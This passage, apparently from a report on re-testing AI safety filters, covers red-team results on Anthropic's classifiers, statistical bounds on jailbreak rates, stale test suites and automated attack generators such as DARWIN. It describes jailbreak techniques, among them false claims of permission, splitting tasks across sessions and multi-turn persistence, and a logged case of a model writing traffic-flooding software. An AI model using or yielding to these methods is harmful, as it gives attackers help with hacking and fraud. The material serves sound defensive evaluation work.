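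However, that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to sell. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. They evaluated this version with automated tests, and the red-teamers had not attacked it. The 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak and the 0.38-point rise in refusals are therefore results from different systems.

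The programmer Simon Willison objected that Anthropic had required a single jailbreak to work on all ten questions, when one that worked on only some of them would still be worrying. The results partly support him. Nine reports included answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard, although Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers scored well for length rather than usefulness.

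In a public test in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic made the attackers' task easier by leaving the filters unchanged throughout and giving participants an automatic grader, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

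The second generation includes a classifier that reads each answer together with the prompt that produced it, since a disguised answer may look harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) paid red-teamers to attack four systems in turn. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Running costs are given relative to those of the first generation.

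| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Running cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Same, with a cheap first screen | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Same, with a probe as the screen | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

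The last row describes the production system. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. The fall in running cost is the clearest improvement. If the first generation added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, 3.5% of that is a little under 1%, which agrees with Anthropic's figure of about 1%.

The gain in robustness is less certain. One find in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 0.028 per 1,000, a range that includes the rates of all three other systems. Cunningham and colleagues also changed half of the questions and raised the rewards partway through the series. The three newer systems are probably harder to break, since they all have lower rates than the first generation, but the counts are too small to rank them against each other.

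The improvement in false positives depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the original study to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for their own build of the first generation.

Both studies also found failures outside the classifiers. In the 2025 programme, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the filter had flagged it. The company didn't count this as a classifier failure, which is fair for research. But the answer would have been just as useful to an attacker, so a re-test needs to cover the whole deployed system.

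### What zero successes can establish

Finding no jailbreak doesn't mean that the success rate is zero. Suppose red-teamers spend 1,000 hours on a system without a success. If successes arrive independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT).

The 95% upper bound is the success rate λ, per hour, at which the chance of seeing no successes in 1,000 hours falls to 5%. Setting e^(−1000λ) = 0.05 gives λ = ln(20)/1000, or about 0.003, so the testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about three successes per 1,000 hours. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because ln(20) is close to 3 and the bound after T hours without a success is about 3/T.

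Three successes per 1,000 hours is one every 333 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work by one person. So even if testers find no jailbreak in 1,000 hours, a single determined attacker could still expect to break the system within two months. The same calculation gives an upper bound of about 1.7 per 1,000 hours for Anthropic's production system, which had no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours.

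The bound assumes that hour 900 is no more likely to bring a success than hour 9. But attackers who learn become more likely to succeed over time, as they find out which ideas the filter blocks, build tools and combine partial successes. In the 2025 public test, which lasted seven days, all four participants who finished did so in the last two. If they had been equally likely to finish on any day, the chance of this would have been (2/7)⁴, or about 0.7%. Part of the reason is that participants had eight levels to get through and Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day. But real attackers also need time to work through a problem, and they also respond to money.

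A clean result is much less reassuring if the success rate rises during testing. Suppose the rate starts at zero and grows in proportion to the hours already spent. By the same reasoning, 1,000 hours without a success are compatible with a rate as high as six per 1,000 hours by the end of the test. The upper bound on expected successes over the next 1,000 hours is then nine, compared with three under a constant rate.

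Adding up hours from many people hides the same problem, because a crowd can accumulate thousands of hours without many of its members spending as long as a successful jailbreak can take. The public test's 3,700 hours come to about 11 hours per participant. In the later tests of the first-generation system, the four jailbreaks that got answers to every question took an average of 27 hours each, according to the people who found them.

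The bound also doesn't apply to better attackers than the ones in the test. Participants in Anthropic's paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests, which look for misbehaviour by the model itself, doesn't establish reliability across settings.

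The rate can also rise suddenly. AISI's result took only 10 minutes because somebody else had already found the jailbreak and made it public. Inventing one for the other system took seven hours, and anyone who later obtained a working copy would have needed far less time. An effort figure therefore goes out of date as public knowledge grows, even if the filter and the chatbot stay the same.

### Why re-test a system that someone will break anyway?

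AISI has jailbroken every system it has tested, and Nasr and colleagues got past all 12 defences they tested. Re-testing is still useful if it measures how much effort a jailbreak takes, because that effort has varied from minutes to days and can fall without warning. A re-test that checks only whether an attacker can succeed can fairly be criticised as pointless, because everyone knows the result in advance.

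Making a filter harder to beat offers protection because many would-be attackers have little skill, time or money. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. Nasr and colleagues have a low opinion of filters but still think they are useful against unsophisticated attackers. An attacker who needs thousands of attempts is also easier to notice, because they will set off the filter repeatedly. Anthropic says that outside its public test it could investigate such users and update the classifiers before the attacks succeed.

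Delaying attackers also helps defenders, even if every safeguard eventually fails. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when malicious users can exploit it in practice. During that time, software companies can fix vulnerabilities and governments can prepare.

Re-testing also leads to fixes. The AI Security Institute says its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. Davies told The New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. Each fix should force attackers to put in the effort of finding another jailbreak, but Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks.

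The reply has limits, because a few hours of expert work won't deter a government or a well-funded criminal group. An attacker who finds a jailbreak in a day may also be able to use it for weeks. Anthropic needed most of three weeks to prepare a new classifier for Fable 5, even though it knew about the problem. And one company's strong safeguards do little against a user who can switch to an equally capable model that is easier to jailbreak. Timm and colleagues found that the effort needed for a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between leading models, so a user who only wants an answer can choose the easiest one.

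## How a test suite goes stale

Skilled red-teamers are scarce and expensive, so much routine re-testing relies on fixed evaluation suites, many of them public. A suite is stale when its scores no longer indicate how a system performs against current attacks. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) reports an earlier case in computer security, where intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s became obsolete within two years of release but remained in wide use for over a decade.

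A suite can go stale through saturation, contamination, tuning to the test or loss of coverage. Several of these can happen to the same suite, but each leaves different signs.

### Saturation

A suite is saturated when the best systems all score about the same, close to the highest score anyone has reached. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure this with the scores of the top five systems. They divide the gap between first and fifth place by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. If the result is R, their saturation index is

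e^(−R²),

which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Suppose the best system blocks 99% of 400 attacks and the fifth-best blocks 97%. The index is then about 0.8, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied had high or very high saturation. But that count depends on a debatable choice. To stop very large suites from dominating, they calculate the standard error as if each suite had only the square root of its real number of prompts. Counting all 400 prompts in the example lowers the index to about 0.02. When they counted every prompt in the 60 benchmarks, the order barely changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category.

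Safety tests saturate too. OpenAI reported in an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 that its standard tests for disallowed content had become "relatively saturated." It now uses harder conversations from real traffic, chosen because its existing models did not yet handle them well.

A tester would see one version after another score 98% or 99%, with differences too small to mean anything. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a suite measures the right thing, saturation can mean that the problem is solved. The tester can't tell from the scores alone whether it is.

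### Contamination

Contamination means that a suite's prompts have entered the training data of the chatbot or filter under test. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) reports that JailbreakBench's public repositories contain harmful questions and 1,803 chatbot responses to jailbreaks, stored as plain text. A company collecting text from the web could easily pick them up by accident.

Contamination shows up as a high score on the public prompts and a much lower one on new prompts of the same kind. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available filters for this gap, using 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the best filter overall, judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

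Young reports that every filter did worse on the new prompts, but the two sets contain different shares of attacks. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, while nearly all the new ones are attacks, so a filter that rarely blocks anything will look worse on the new set. The accuracy of Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, yet Young's totals imply little or no drop in the share of attacks it caught, which was about 22% on the public set and between 19% and 27% on the new one. Qwen3Guard, by contrast, caught about 90% of the public attacks but only about a third of the new ones.

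Even that doesn't prove contamination, as Young acknowledges. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as ordinary business or research, whereas JailbreakBench's requests are blunt. Qwen3Guard may have done badly because the new attacks were different in kind, even if it was never trained on the public ones. A cleaner experiment would use new prompts written in the same style as the old ones.

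### Tuning to the test

Developers can also deliberately train a system on the listed attacks, or patch them one by one. For *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers put each harmful request from HarmBench, a widely used public suite, into several kinds of jailbreak, which gave them between 830 and 1,330 training examples. They were right to report their results on other test sets, because a HarmBench score would have shown mainly that the training worked on the requests it had used.

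McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* that developers who obtain the model that judges a suite's answers can build it into their product. The product can then get a perfect score by withholding every answer the judge would mark as unsafe. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* suggests, only as a hypothesis, that a model may score better by learning a test's format, without seeing any of its questions.

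After such tuning, a tester would see large gains on the listed attacks and little change elsewhere. The tuned system may also start blocking harmless requests that look like those attacks. A possible example comes from the industry consortium MLCommons. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on plain harmful requests and on the same requests inside known jailbreaks. Three models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. They may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, although Maple and colleagues also consider genuine robustness, judging errors and failure to understand the altered prompts. Testing harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks would help to separate these explanations.

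### Loss of coverage

A test suite loses coverage when attackers start using jailbreak families that it doesn't contain. This is the hardest kind of staleness to notice because the score doesn't change. Testers can find it only by comparing the suite's list of families with attacks reported elsewhere.

Attacks that unfold over several turns are the most obvious gap. In a 2025 talk, *Dynamic & Stateful Evals of Safety on the Frontier*, Wong argued that single-turn tests can rarely detect covert attacks spread over many steps. Even the MLCommons suite, released in October 2026, covers only single-turn text attacks. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on jailbreak robustness, found that many suites cover only a few attack types and models, and warned that their conclusions may be out of date.

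### Leaving out a whole dataset

A suite can also be uninformative from the start if it comes from the same sources as the filter's training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates scores. Fomin combined 18 datasets into a collection of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and trained probes to tell the malicious prompts from the harmless ones. The collection includes direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless material such as office emails.

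The usual way to test such a probe is to shuffle all the prompts, train on four fifths of them and test on the rest. Every dataset then appears in both training and testing. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing:

1. Set aside one entire dataset.
2. Train the probe on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat until each dataset has had its turn.

Fomin merged two datasets because they were very similar, which left 17 rounds. The table shows AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one.

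| Model that the probe reads | Shuffled test | Whole dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For the Llama probe, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Results varied widely between datasets. On the six datasets with official test prompts, the probe's accuracy was between 1 and 25 points higher when it had trained on the same source. When Fomin left HarmBench out of the training data, the probe caught only 43% of HarmBench prompts.

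In the shuffled test, a probe can raise its score by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, so a probe that recognises the layout of an office email can label the whole email collection correctly without learning anything about attacks. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset correctly 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

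To look for such shortcuts, Fomin split the activations into simpler features and examined the 50 that most influenced the probe's decision. If feature j has weight wⱼ in the full probe and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ when dataset i is left out, its retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ).

A feature that reflects attacks in general should keep most of its weight whichever dataset is left out. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if leaving out a dataset could cut its weight by more than half. By this rule, 28% of the top features were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. The Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% depending on the cutoff, so it is only a rough estimate. *False Sense of Security* also found that similar probes had learned trigger words and instruction patterns instead of harmfulness.

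It is less clear that these shortcuts cause the gap. Removing them changed the Llama probe's AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features made up for the loss. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points. The one-sided datasets don't explain the whole gap either, since it still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts. Some of the lost accuracy comes from the threshold, since the best setting ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

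Leaving one dataset out of training may still overstate detection if a similar dataset stays in. HarmBench resembles AdvBench, an older collection of harmful requests. When Fomin left out the whole category that includes both, detection across the two fell from 71% to 45%. The method also doesn't test adaptive attacks, and Fomin's probes are much simpler than the filters around a product such as Fable 5. The numbers therefore don't transfer to commercial filters, but they are a good reason to ask where a filter's test prompts came from.

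### HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench today

Researchers released HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench in 2024 and still use them. HarmBench, designed for comparing automated attacks, has 400 harmful requests and its own trained judge. StrongREJECT combines harmful requests with a scoring method. JailbreakBench also includes a store of past attacks. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, a defence paper from May 2026, tests on StrongREJECT's requests and also builds new attacks from them.

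The requests no longer reveal much about well-defended models when used as written. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that HarmBench's prompts succeeded against ten models 10.6% of the time on average, and StrongREJECT's 3.5%. Rewording the prompts raised those averages to 79% and 88%. Repetition also makes the suites smaller than they look. More than 45% of the prompts in AdvBench, on which later suites drew, are nearly identical to another prompt in it. HarmBench has less repetition, but still more than an ordinary set of maths problems that Golchin and Wetter used for comparison.

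JailbreakBench's stored attacks are the clearest example of outdated tests. They come from five attack methods aimed at Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all several generations old.

The judges have lasted better than the prompts. StrongREJECT's method scores a refusal as zero and other answers by how specific and convincing they are, so a useless answer scores low even if the model didn't refuse. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that this method agreed well with human judgments on two datasets, and that HarmBench's judge remained competitive. All the judges did worse on difficult answers that were not refusals.

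MLCommons tries to avoid the same problem by keeping its attacks secret and letting only authorised reviewers see them. McGregor and colleagues, who favour this approach, rated 26 benchmarks from 0 to 100 on precautions against ageing. Most public ones scored close to zero, while an earlier MLCommons safety benchmark scored 75. HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench were not among the 26, and some of the researchers had worked on the MLCommons benchmark. The ratings also reflect expert opinion about precautions, not how long scores stayed informative. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of theirs were private. Secrecy clearly makes it harder to train on the exact prompts, but there is little evidence yet on how much longer it keeps a suite useful.

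### When a score rises from 80% to 99%

If a provider retrains its filter and the share of a suite's attacks that it blocks rises from 80% to 99%, the filter may be much better at blocking jailbreaks in general, or it may only be better at blocking the ones in the suite.

The tester should first check that the measurement hasn't changed. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored attacks that translate requests into less common languages. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the attacks as successful, while one that used StrongREJECT's criteria counted 2.7%. Many of the answers only translated the request back into English.

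The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt has an independent 1.1% chance of success, an attacker who gets 20 attempts per request succeeds on about 20% of requests. Cutting the attempts to one would raise the share of requests blocked from about 80% to about 99% with no change to the filter.

If the judge and the number of attempts are the same, four further checks can help:

- **Newly found attacks.** The tester collects attacks that appeared after the provider finished training the new filter, and runs both versions of the filter on them. The old version is essential. New attacks may simply be harder, so a low score for the new filter doesn't show that it failed to improve.
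- **A split by date.** The tester sorts the suite's attacks by when they became public. Suppose 950 of 1,000 attacks predate the end of training and the filter blocks all of them, but it blocks only 40 of the 50 later ones. The total is 99%, while the figure for recent attacks is still 80%.
- **A held-out family.** The provider trains copies of both versions without any examples of one family, such as role play, and tests them on that family. An outside tester can't do this with a finished filter, because only the provider knows and controls what went into it.
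- **Paraphrases of old items.** The tester rewrites the old attacks in new words and confirms that each still asks for the same harmful thing. A heavy rewrite may amount to a new attack, so light changes are a better test of whether the filter memorised the wording.

The invented results below show what the tester might find.

| Test | Old filter blocks | New filter, if better | New filter, if the suite is exhausted |
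|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| Paraphrases | 78% | 96% | 81% |
| Newly found attacks | 55% | 76% | 56% |
| Held-out family | 50% | 68% | 49% |
| Harmless requests in the style of the attacks | 4% | 4% | 30% |

Results will often be mixed. A filter might do well on paraphrases but no better than before on new families. That is still a real improvement against known attacks, and the provider should describe it that way. A high rate of blocked harmless requests in the last row would suggest that the filter has learned the surface features of attacks, as some of the MLCommons models may have done.

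Small samples can make these checks misleading. If a tester finds 20 new attacks and the filter blocks 18, its true block rate could be from about 68% to 99%. The tester also learns far less from 20 variations on one trick than from 20 different attacks.

### What old suites still catch

A stale suite is still worth keeping because, although providers learn little from a high score on it, a drop in the score can reveal a new fault. If a filter blocked 990 of 1,000 old attacks last month and blocks 930 today, with the same judge and number of attempts, something has broken. The cause could be retraining, a change of threshold or an update to the chatbot.

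Old attacks also still work on some current systems. Maple and colleagues used only known techniques, which raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%. The average rise for the three smallest models was about 21 points, although three models are too few to show much about the effect of size. Timm and colleagues, who found dozens of universal jailbreaks by combining popular techniques, treat resistance to such attacks as a minimum standard. They reason that a company can easily find these weaknesses with cheap automated searches, which attackers can run just as cheaply, and fix them with defences already common in the industry.

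Adding new attack families to a suite is no reason to delete the old ones, but testers should look at individual attacks as well as the total score. If an update blocks ten old attacks that used to get through and lets through ten others that the filter used to block, a score of 99% stays the same even though ten old jailbreaks work again.

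## Adding new attack families to a test suite

When a new jailbreak appears, testers have to decide whether to file it under an existing family or create a new one. Creating a family for every rewording fills the suite with copies of the same attack, but testers who file everything under existing families may not notice that attackers have found a new weakness.

### Telling a new family from a variant

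A variant changes the wording, subject or packaging of a known attack, while a new family gets past the filter for a different reason. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for telling the two apart in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. It sorts single-message attacks into four groups by how they work: altering the wording while keeping the meaning, hiding the request in an encoding or an unusual format, openly trying to override the rules (for example with role play), and arranging harmless and harmful pieces within one prompt. The type of harm doesn't affect the grouping. Role play that asks for help with fraud belongs with role play that asks for help with weapons, because both exploit the same weakness.

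If an attack fits none of the existing branches, Maple and colleagues first try sharpening the definitions. If that doesn't work, they write down what is new about the attack, look for others that use the same trick, add a trial branch and re-sort the whole collection. They keep the branch only if it helps explain the attacks, so a one-off attack doesn't get its own family. Old branches keep their meaning, so nobody has to relabel attacks from earlier versions.

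Splitting a harmful task across separate sessions is a borderline case, but there is good reason to treat it as a separate family from gradual escalation, because the two need different defences. Both spread a request over many messages, but escalation relies on the conversation so far to make each further step seem natural, so a filter that reads whole conversations has a chance of catching it. Splitting works because no single session contains enough to look harmful, and a filter can't catch well-executed splitting without comparing sessions. By the same reasoning, rewriting a request in classical Chinese, one of the new threats that Sangfor found, is probably a variant of switching languages.

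How a test suite divides attacks into families affects its scores. Suppose a suite has five families that count equally, and a filter blocks 95% of attacks in four of them and 50% in the fifth. The average is 86%. Splitting the weak family into two, each with the same 50% block rate, lowers the average to 80%, although the filter and the attacks are the same. The number of families is also a poor measure of how broad a suite is, because researchers draw the boundaries in different places. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, in *Guarding the Guardrails*, for example, developed their own taxonomy alongside a structured red-teaming challenge.

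### Where new attacks come from

Testers have six main sources of new attacks, and each supplies some kinds much more readily than others.

| Source | Attacks it tends to supply | Attacks it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | Common attacks that a filter or an analyst noticed | Successful attacks that look like ordinary conversation |
| Red teams | Attacks on the products and questions in the contract | Attacks that take longer than the contract allows |
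| Bug bounties | Attacks that satisfy the prize rules | Attacks that pay little, or that the finder would rather use |
| Confidential reports | Serious attacks on one company's product | Attacks known only to people who don't report them |
| Research papers | Automated attacks, often on small downloadable models | Attacks too recent for anyone to have written up |
| Forums | Attacks that are popular and easy to copy | Attacks that their finders keep secret |

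Combining sources helps because they miss different attacks. Maple and colleagues searched academic databases for work from 2015 to 2025, but they also used practitioners' online lists because several important techniques had circulated there before formal publication. They warn that well-known styles such as role play crowd out less visible methods in informal collections. Their own search is also biased, since it accepted only sources in English.

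In bug bounties, companies pay outsiders to report weaknesses, so the prices influence what people look for. Cisco's security research group, Talos, found one researcher who had given an AI model the payment scale of a software bounty, from $100 for minor flaws to $1,600 for the most serious, and had the model rank findings by payout. Talos also found many unskilled users who had models write and submit low-value reports that the users probably couldn't explain. These reports were about software flaws, but jailbreak bounties will probably attract similar ones, so testers should reproduce a reported jailbreak before adding it to a suite.

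Testers who receive confidential reports of jailbreaks must decide what to publish and when. In ordinary software, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the company privately and publishes after the fix. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, a collaboration with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explores how far such practices can work for AI safeguards. One difference is that a jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so publishing it after one company's fix could expose the others. A tester can still use such an attack in a secret part of the suite and publish only its family and success rate.

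### What real attackers typed

Attackers don't normally publish their prompts, but *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (Axios, 2026) reports that some exposed their prompt logs online by mistake. In August 2026, Cisco Talos published an analysis of these logs, which came from computers running AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

Talos found that attackers usually just claimed to have permission for what they asked, and the model complied. They said that they owned the equipment, or that the job was part of a hacking competition or a bug bounty. Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Some attackers split tasks across sessions, and others saved a general claim of permission in the model's memory so that it applied to every later session. The makers of one attack toolkit avoided refusals by describing hostile actions in neutral words.

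In one case, a person with little programming knowledge claimed to be stress-testing a home network and asked for software that floods a target with traffic. The model supplied it after some questions. It began to object only when the person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs, and by then the basic tool was finished. A suite that scores only the first or last message would miss this failure.

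The logs come from people who carelessly exposed their own files, and careful attackers may use subtler methods. The logs also cover hacking and fraud with coding tools, so they reveal little about how someone would seek help with a biological weapon. Some of the users may have been honest security testers, and at least one attacker gave up on a protected model and switched to one without safeguards, which requires no jailbreak. Even so, most researchers would find plain claims of permission too dull to write a paper about, and the logs are a good reason to include such claims in a suite.

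This family is unusually hard to test well because a user who makes the same claim may be telling the truth. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to help people who look for vulnerabilities professionally. If an honest tester and a criminal send identical messages, a filter that reads only text cannot tell them apart. The suite therefore needs harmless conversations that include the claim, and harmful ones in which later messages contradict it, as the Android TVs did.

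Attackers in the logs also kept arguing after a refusal. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) measured the effect of this kind of persistence on 15 commercial models, tested without the extra filters a product might have. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.2% of single-message attacks and 11.2% of multi-turn attacks succeeded. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 18.1% and 73.4%. Against Amazon's Nova Lite, however, the success rate was about 35 percentage points lower for multi-turn attacks than for single-message ones. Adding multi-turn families to a single-message suite can therefore change which model looks safest.

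### Jailbreak Distillation

Writing new test prompts by hand is slow. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, automated the work by running existing attack programs and keeping their best output. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect seed goals, which are plain harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues took 200 from HarmBench.
2. Choose attack algorithms that turn each request into a jailbreak. They used four for single messages and four for conversations.
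3. Run these programs against a few development models, which serve only to build the suite. They used versions of Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 with seven to nine billion parameters.
4. Put the resulting prompts into a pool of candidates.
5. Count how many development models each candidate jailbreaks, and use a selection rule to choose 500 prompts.

Testers run the expensive attacks only while building the suite. They then give every system the same prompts, whereas in an adaptive test the prompts differ between systems. When the prompts become outdated, testers can repeat the process with newer models and attack programs.

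Zhang and colleagues judge a suite by four measures. Suppose the suite started from G seed goals and testers run it on k evaluation models that were not used to build it.

- Effectiveness is the average attack success rate. If aₘ is the rate against model m, effectiveness is (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ) / k.
- Separability is the share of model pairs that the suite can tell apart. If D pairs have 95% confidence intervals that don't overlap, separability is D / [k(k − 1)/2].
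- Versatility is the share of seed goals that the suite can obtain from a typical model. If at least one prompt succeeds against model m for gₘ of the goals, versatility is (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) / (kG).
- Coverage is the share of seed goals that appear in the suite at all. If C goals have at least one prompt, coverage is C / G.

The table shows results for single-message attacks on ten evaluation models. The last four rows show results for different ways of choosing from the same pool.

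| Suite | Effectiveness | Separability | Versatility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests as written | 18.4% | 75.6% | 18.4% | 100% |
| WildJailbreaks, a public jailbreak collection | 63.2% | 86.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
| Random choice | 53.1% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 95% |
| Most successful prompts | 81.8% | 71.1% | 66.9% | 77.5% |
| Best prompts for each goal in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 85.4% | 100% |
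| Best prompt for each goal, then the most successful | 80.3% | 75.6% | 81.0% | 100% |

Choosing the most successful prompts gives the highest effectiveness, but it leaves out 45 of the 200 goals, presumably the ones that models are best defended against. The rule in the last row includes every goal and lowers effectiveness by only 1.5 points, so it is the better choice for most purposes.

The comparison with HarmBench exaggerates the improvement, because HarmBench's requests contain no jailbreak. The prompts from the best single attack program had an effectiveness of 69.9%, so combining several programs and selecting from their output added about 12 points. Selection matters, since prompts chosen at random from the same pool reached only 53.1%.

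Higher effectiveness can make a suite worse at telling models apart. If every prompt worked on every model, all models would score the same and separability would be zero. Randomly chosen prompts separated 39 of the 45 pairs among ten models, while the most successful prompts separated only 32. To find out whether a new filter is better than the old one, testers need prompts that work on some systems and not on others. The multi-turn suites don't show the same trade-off. In those suites, the rule that takes the best prompts for each goal in turn had the lowest effectiveness of the three selection rules, at 64.0%, and the lowest separability, at 62.2%.

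Replacing the prompts in a suite seems to preserve the ranking of the models. Zhang and colleagues built a second suite that shared no prompts with the original, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82, which means that four of the 45 pairs of models were ranked in the opposite order.

### The limits of four small models

Using small, free models makes the method cheap, but it also affects which attacks get into the suite. An attack that works only on models capable of following complicated instructions would fail on all four development models, so the selection rules would tend to discard it. The four models also have no separate safety filters, so the process picks prompts that overcome refusal training, and these prompts may be poor at testing filters.

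The prompts transferred to larger models of the time. Zhang and colleagues report success rates above 60% on all 13 models in a wider test, including OpenAI's o1. However, in a side experiment in the same paper, the success rate was only 7.0% against a version of Llama 3 hardened with Circuit Breakers. Nasr and colleagues later overcame this defence every time with adaptive attacks. A newly built suite is still fixed, so it misses adaptive attacks just as older suites do.

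*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence about 2026 models. It tested two of the same attack programs, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, but not the prompts that Zhang and colleagues selected. The programs could try up to 60 prompts per request and learn from the answers. TAP succeeded on 53% of HarmBench requests against DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 1.5% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, while AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 75% and 11%, respectively. Fixed prompts from these programs would presumably do worse. A suite built from such prompts might still be useful for testing DeepSeek's model, but it would reveal little about Claude unless testers added stronger attacks.

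### DARWIN, an attacker and a filter that evolve together

The system Qi and colleagues published in July 2026 has an attack generator and a filter that trains on the generated attacks. The generator keeps a pool of strategies that starts at 50 and grows to 200. New strategies come from public documents and discussions, from combining and altering existing ones, and from analysing failed attempts. A candidate enters the pool only if its text differs enough from every existing strategy and it succeeds at least 80% of the time against a small test model.

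During an attack, the generator applies one strategy and, if that fails, adds up to two more on top. It records which sequences work on a given target and uses those more often later. The table shows its results on HarmBench with a limit of 60 queries per request. The last column gives the average score across successful and failed attacks, where 0 is a refusal and 1 is a fully specific and convincing answer.

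| Target | Attack success rate | Average queries | Average answer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.7% | 2.4 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.7% | 18.4 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93.0% | 15.9 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.2% | 28.2 | 0.47 |

The improvement is large, since the best of six earlier methods succeeded on 36.2% of requests against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The answers were less impressive than the success rates. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 0.53 overall, so even the successful ones averaged no more than 0.57. HarmBench also covers many kinds of harm that companies guard against less heavily than biological weapons, so these rates don't apply to the best-protected subjects.

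The filter starts as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and trains for 20 rounds of 500 examples each. In every round, the generator disguises both harmful and harmless prompts and tries to make the current filter misjudge them. Each disguised prompt keeps the label of the original request, and a separate model checks that the meaning hasn't changed. Keeping the original label avoids the main weakness of the self-labelling that Piet and colleagues tried, where a filter that misses an attack learns to treat it as harmless.

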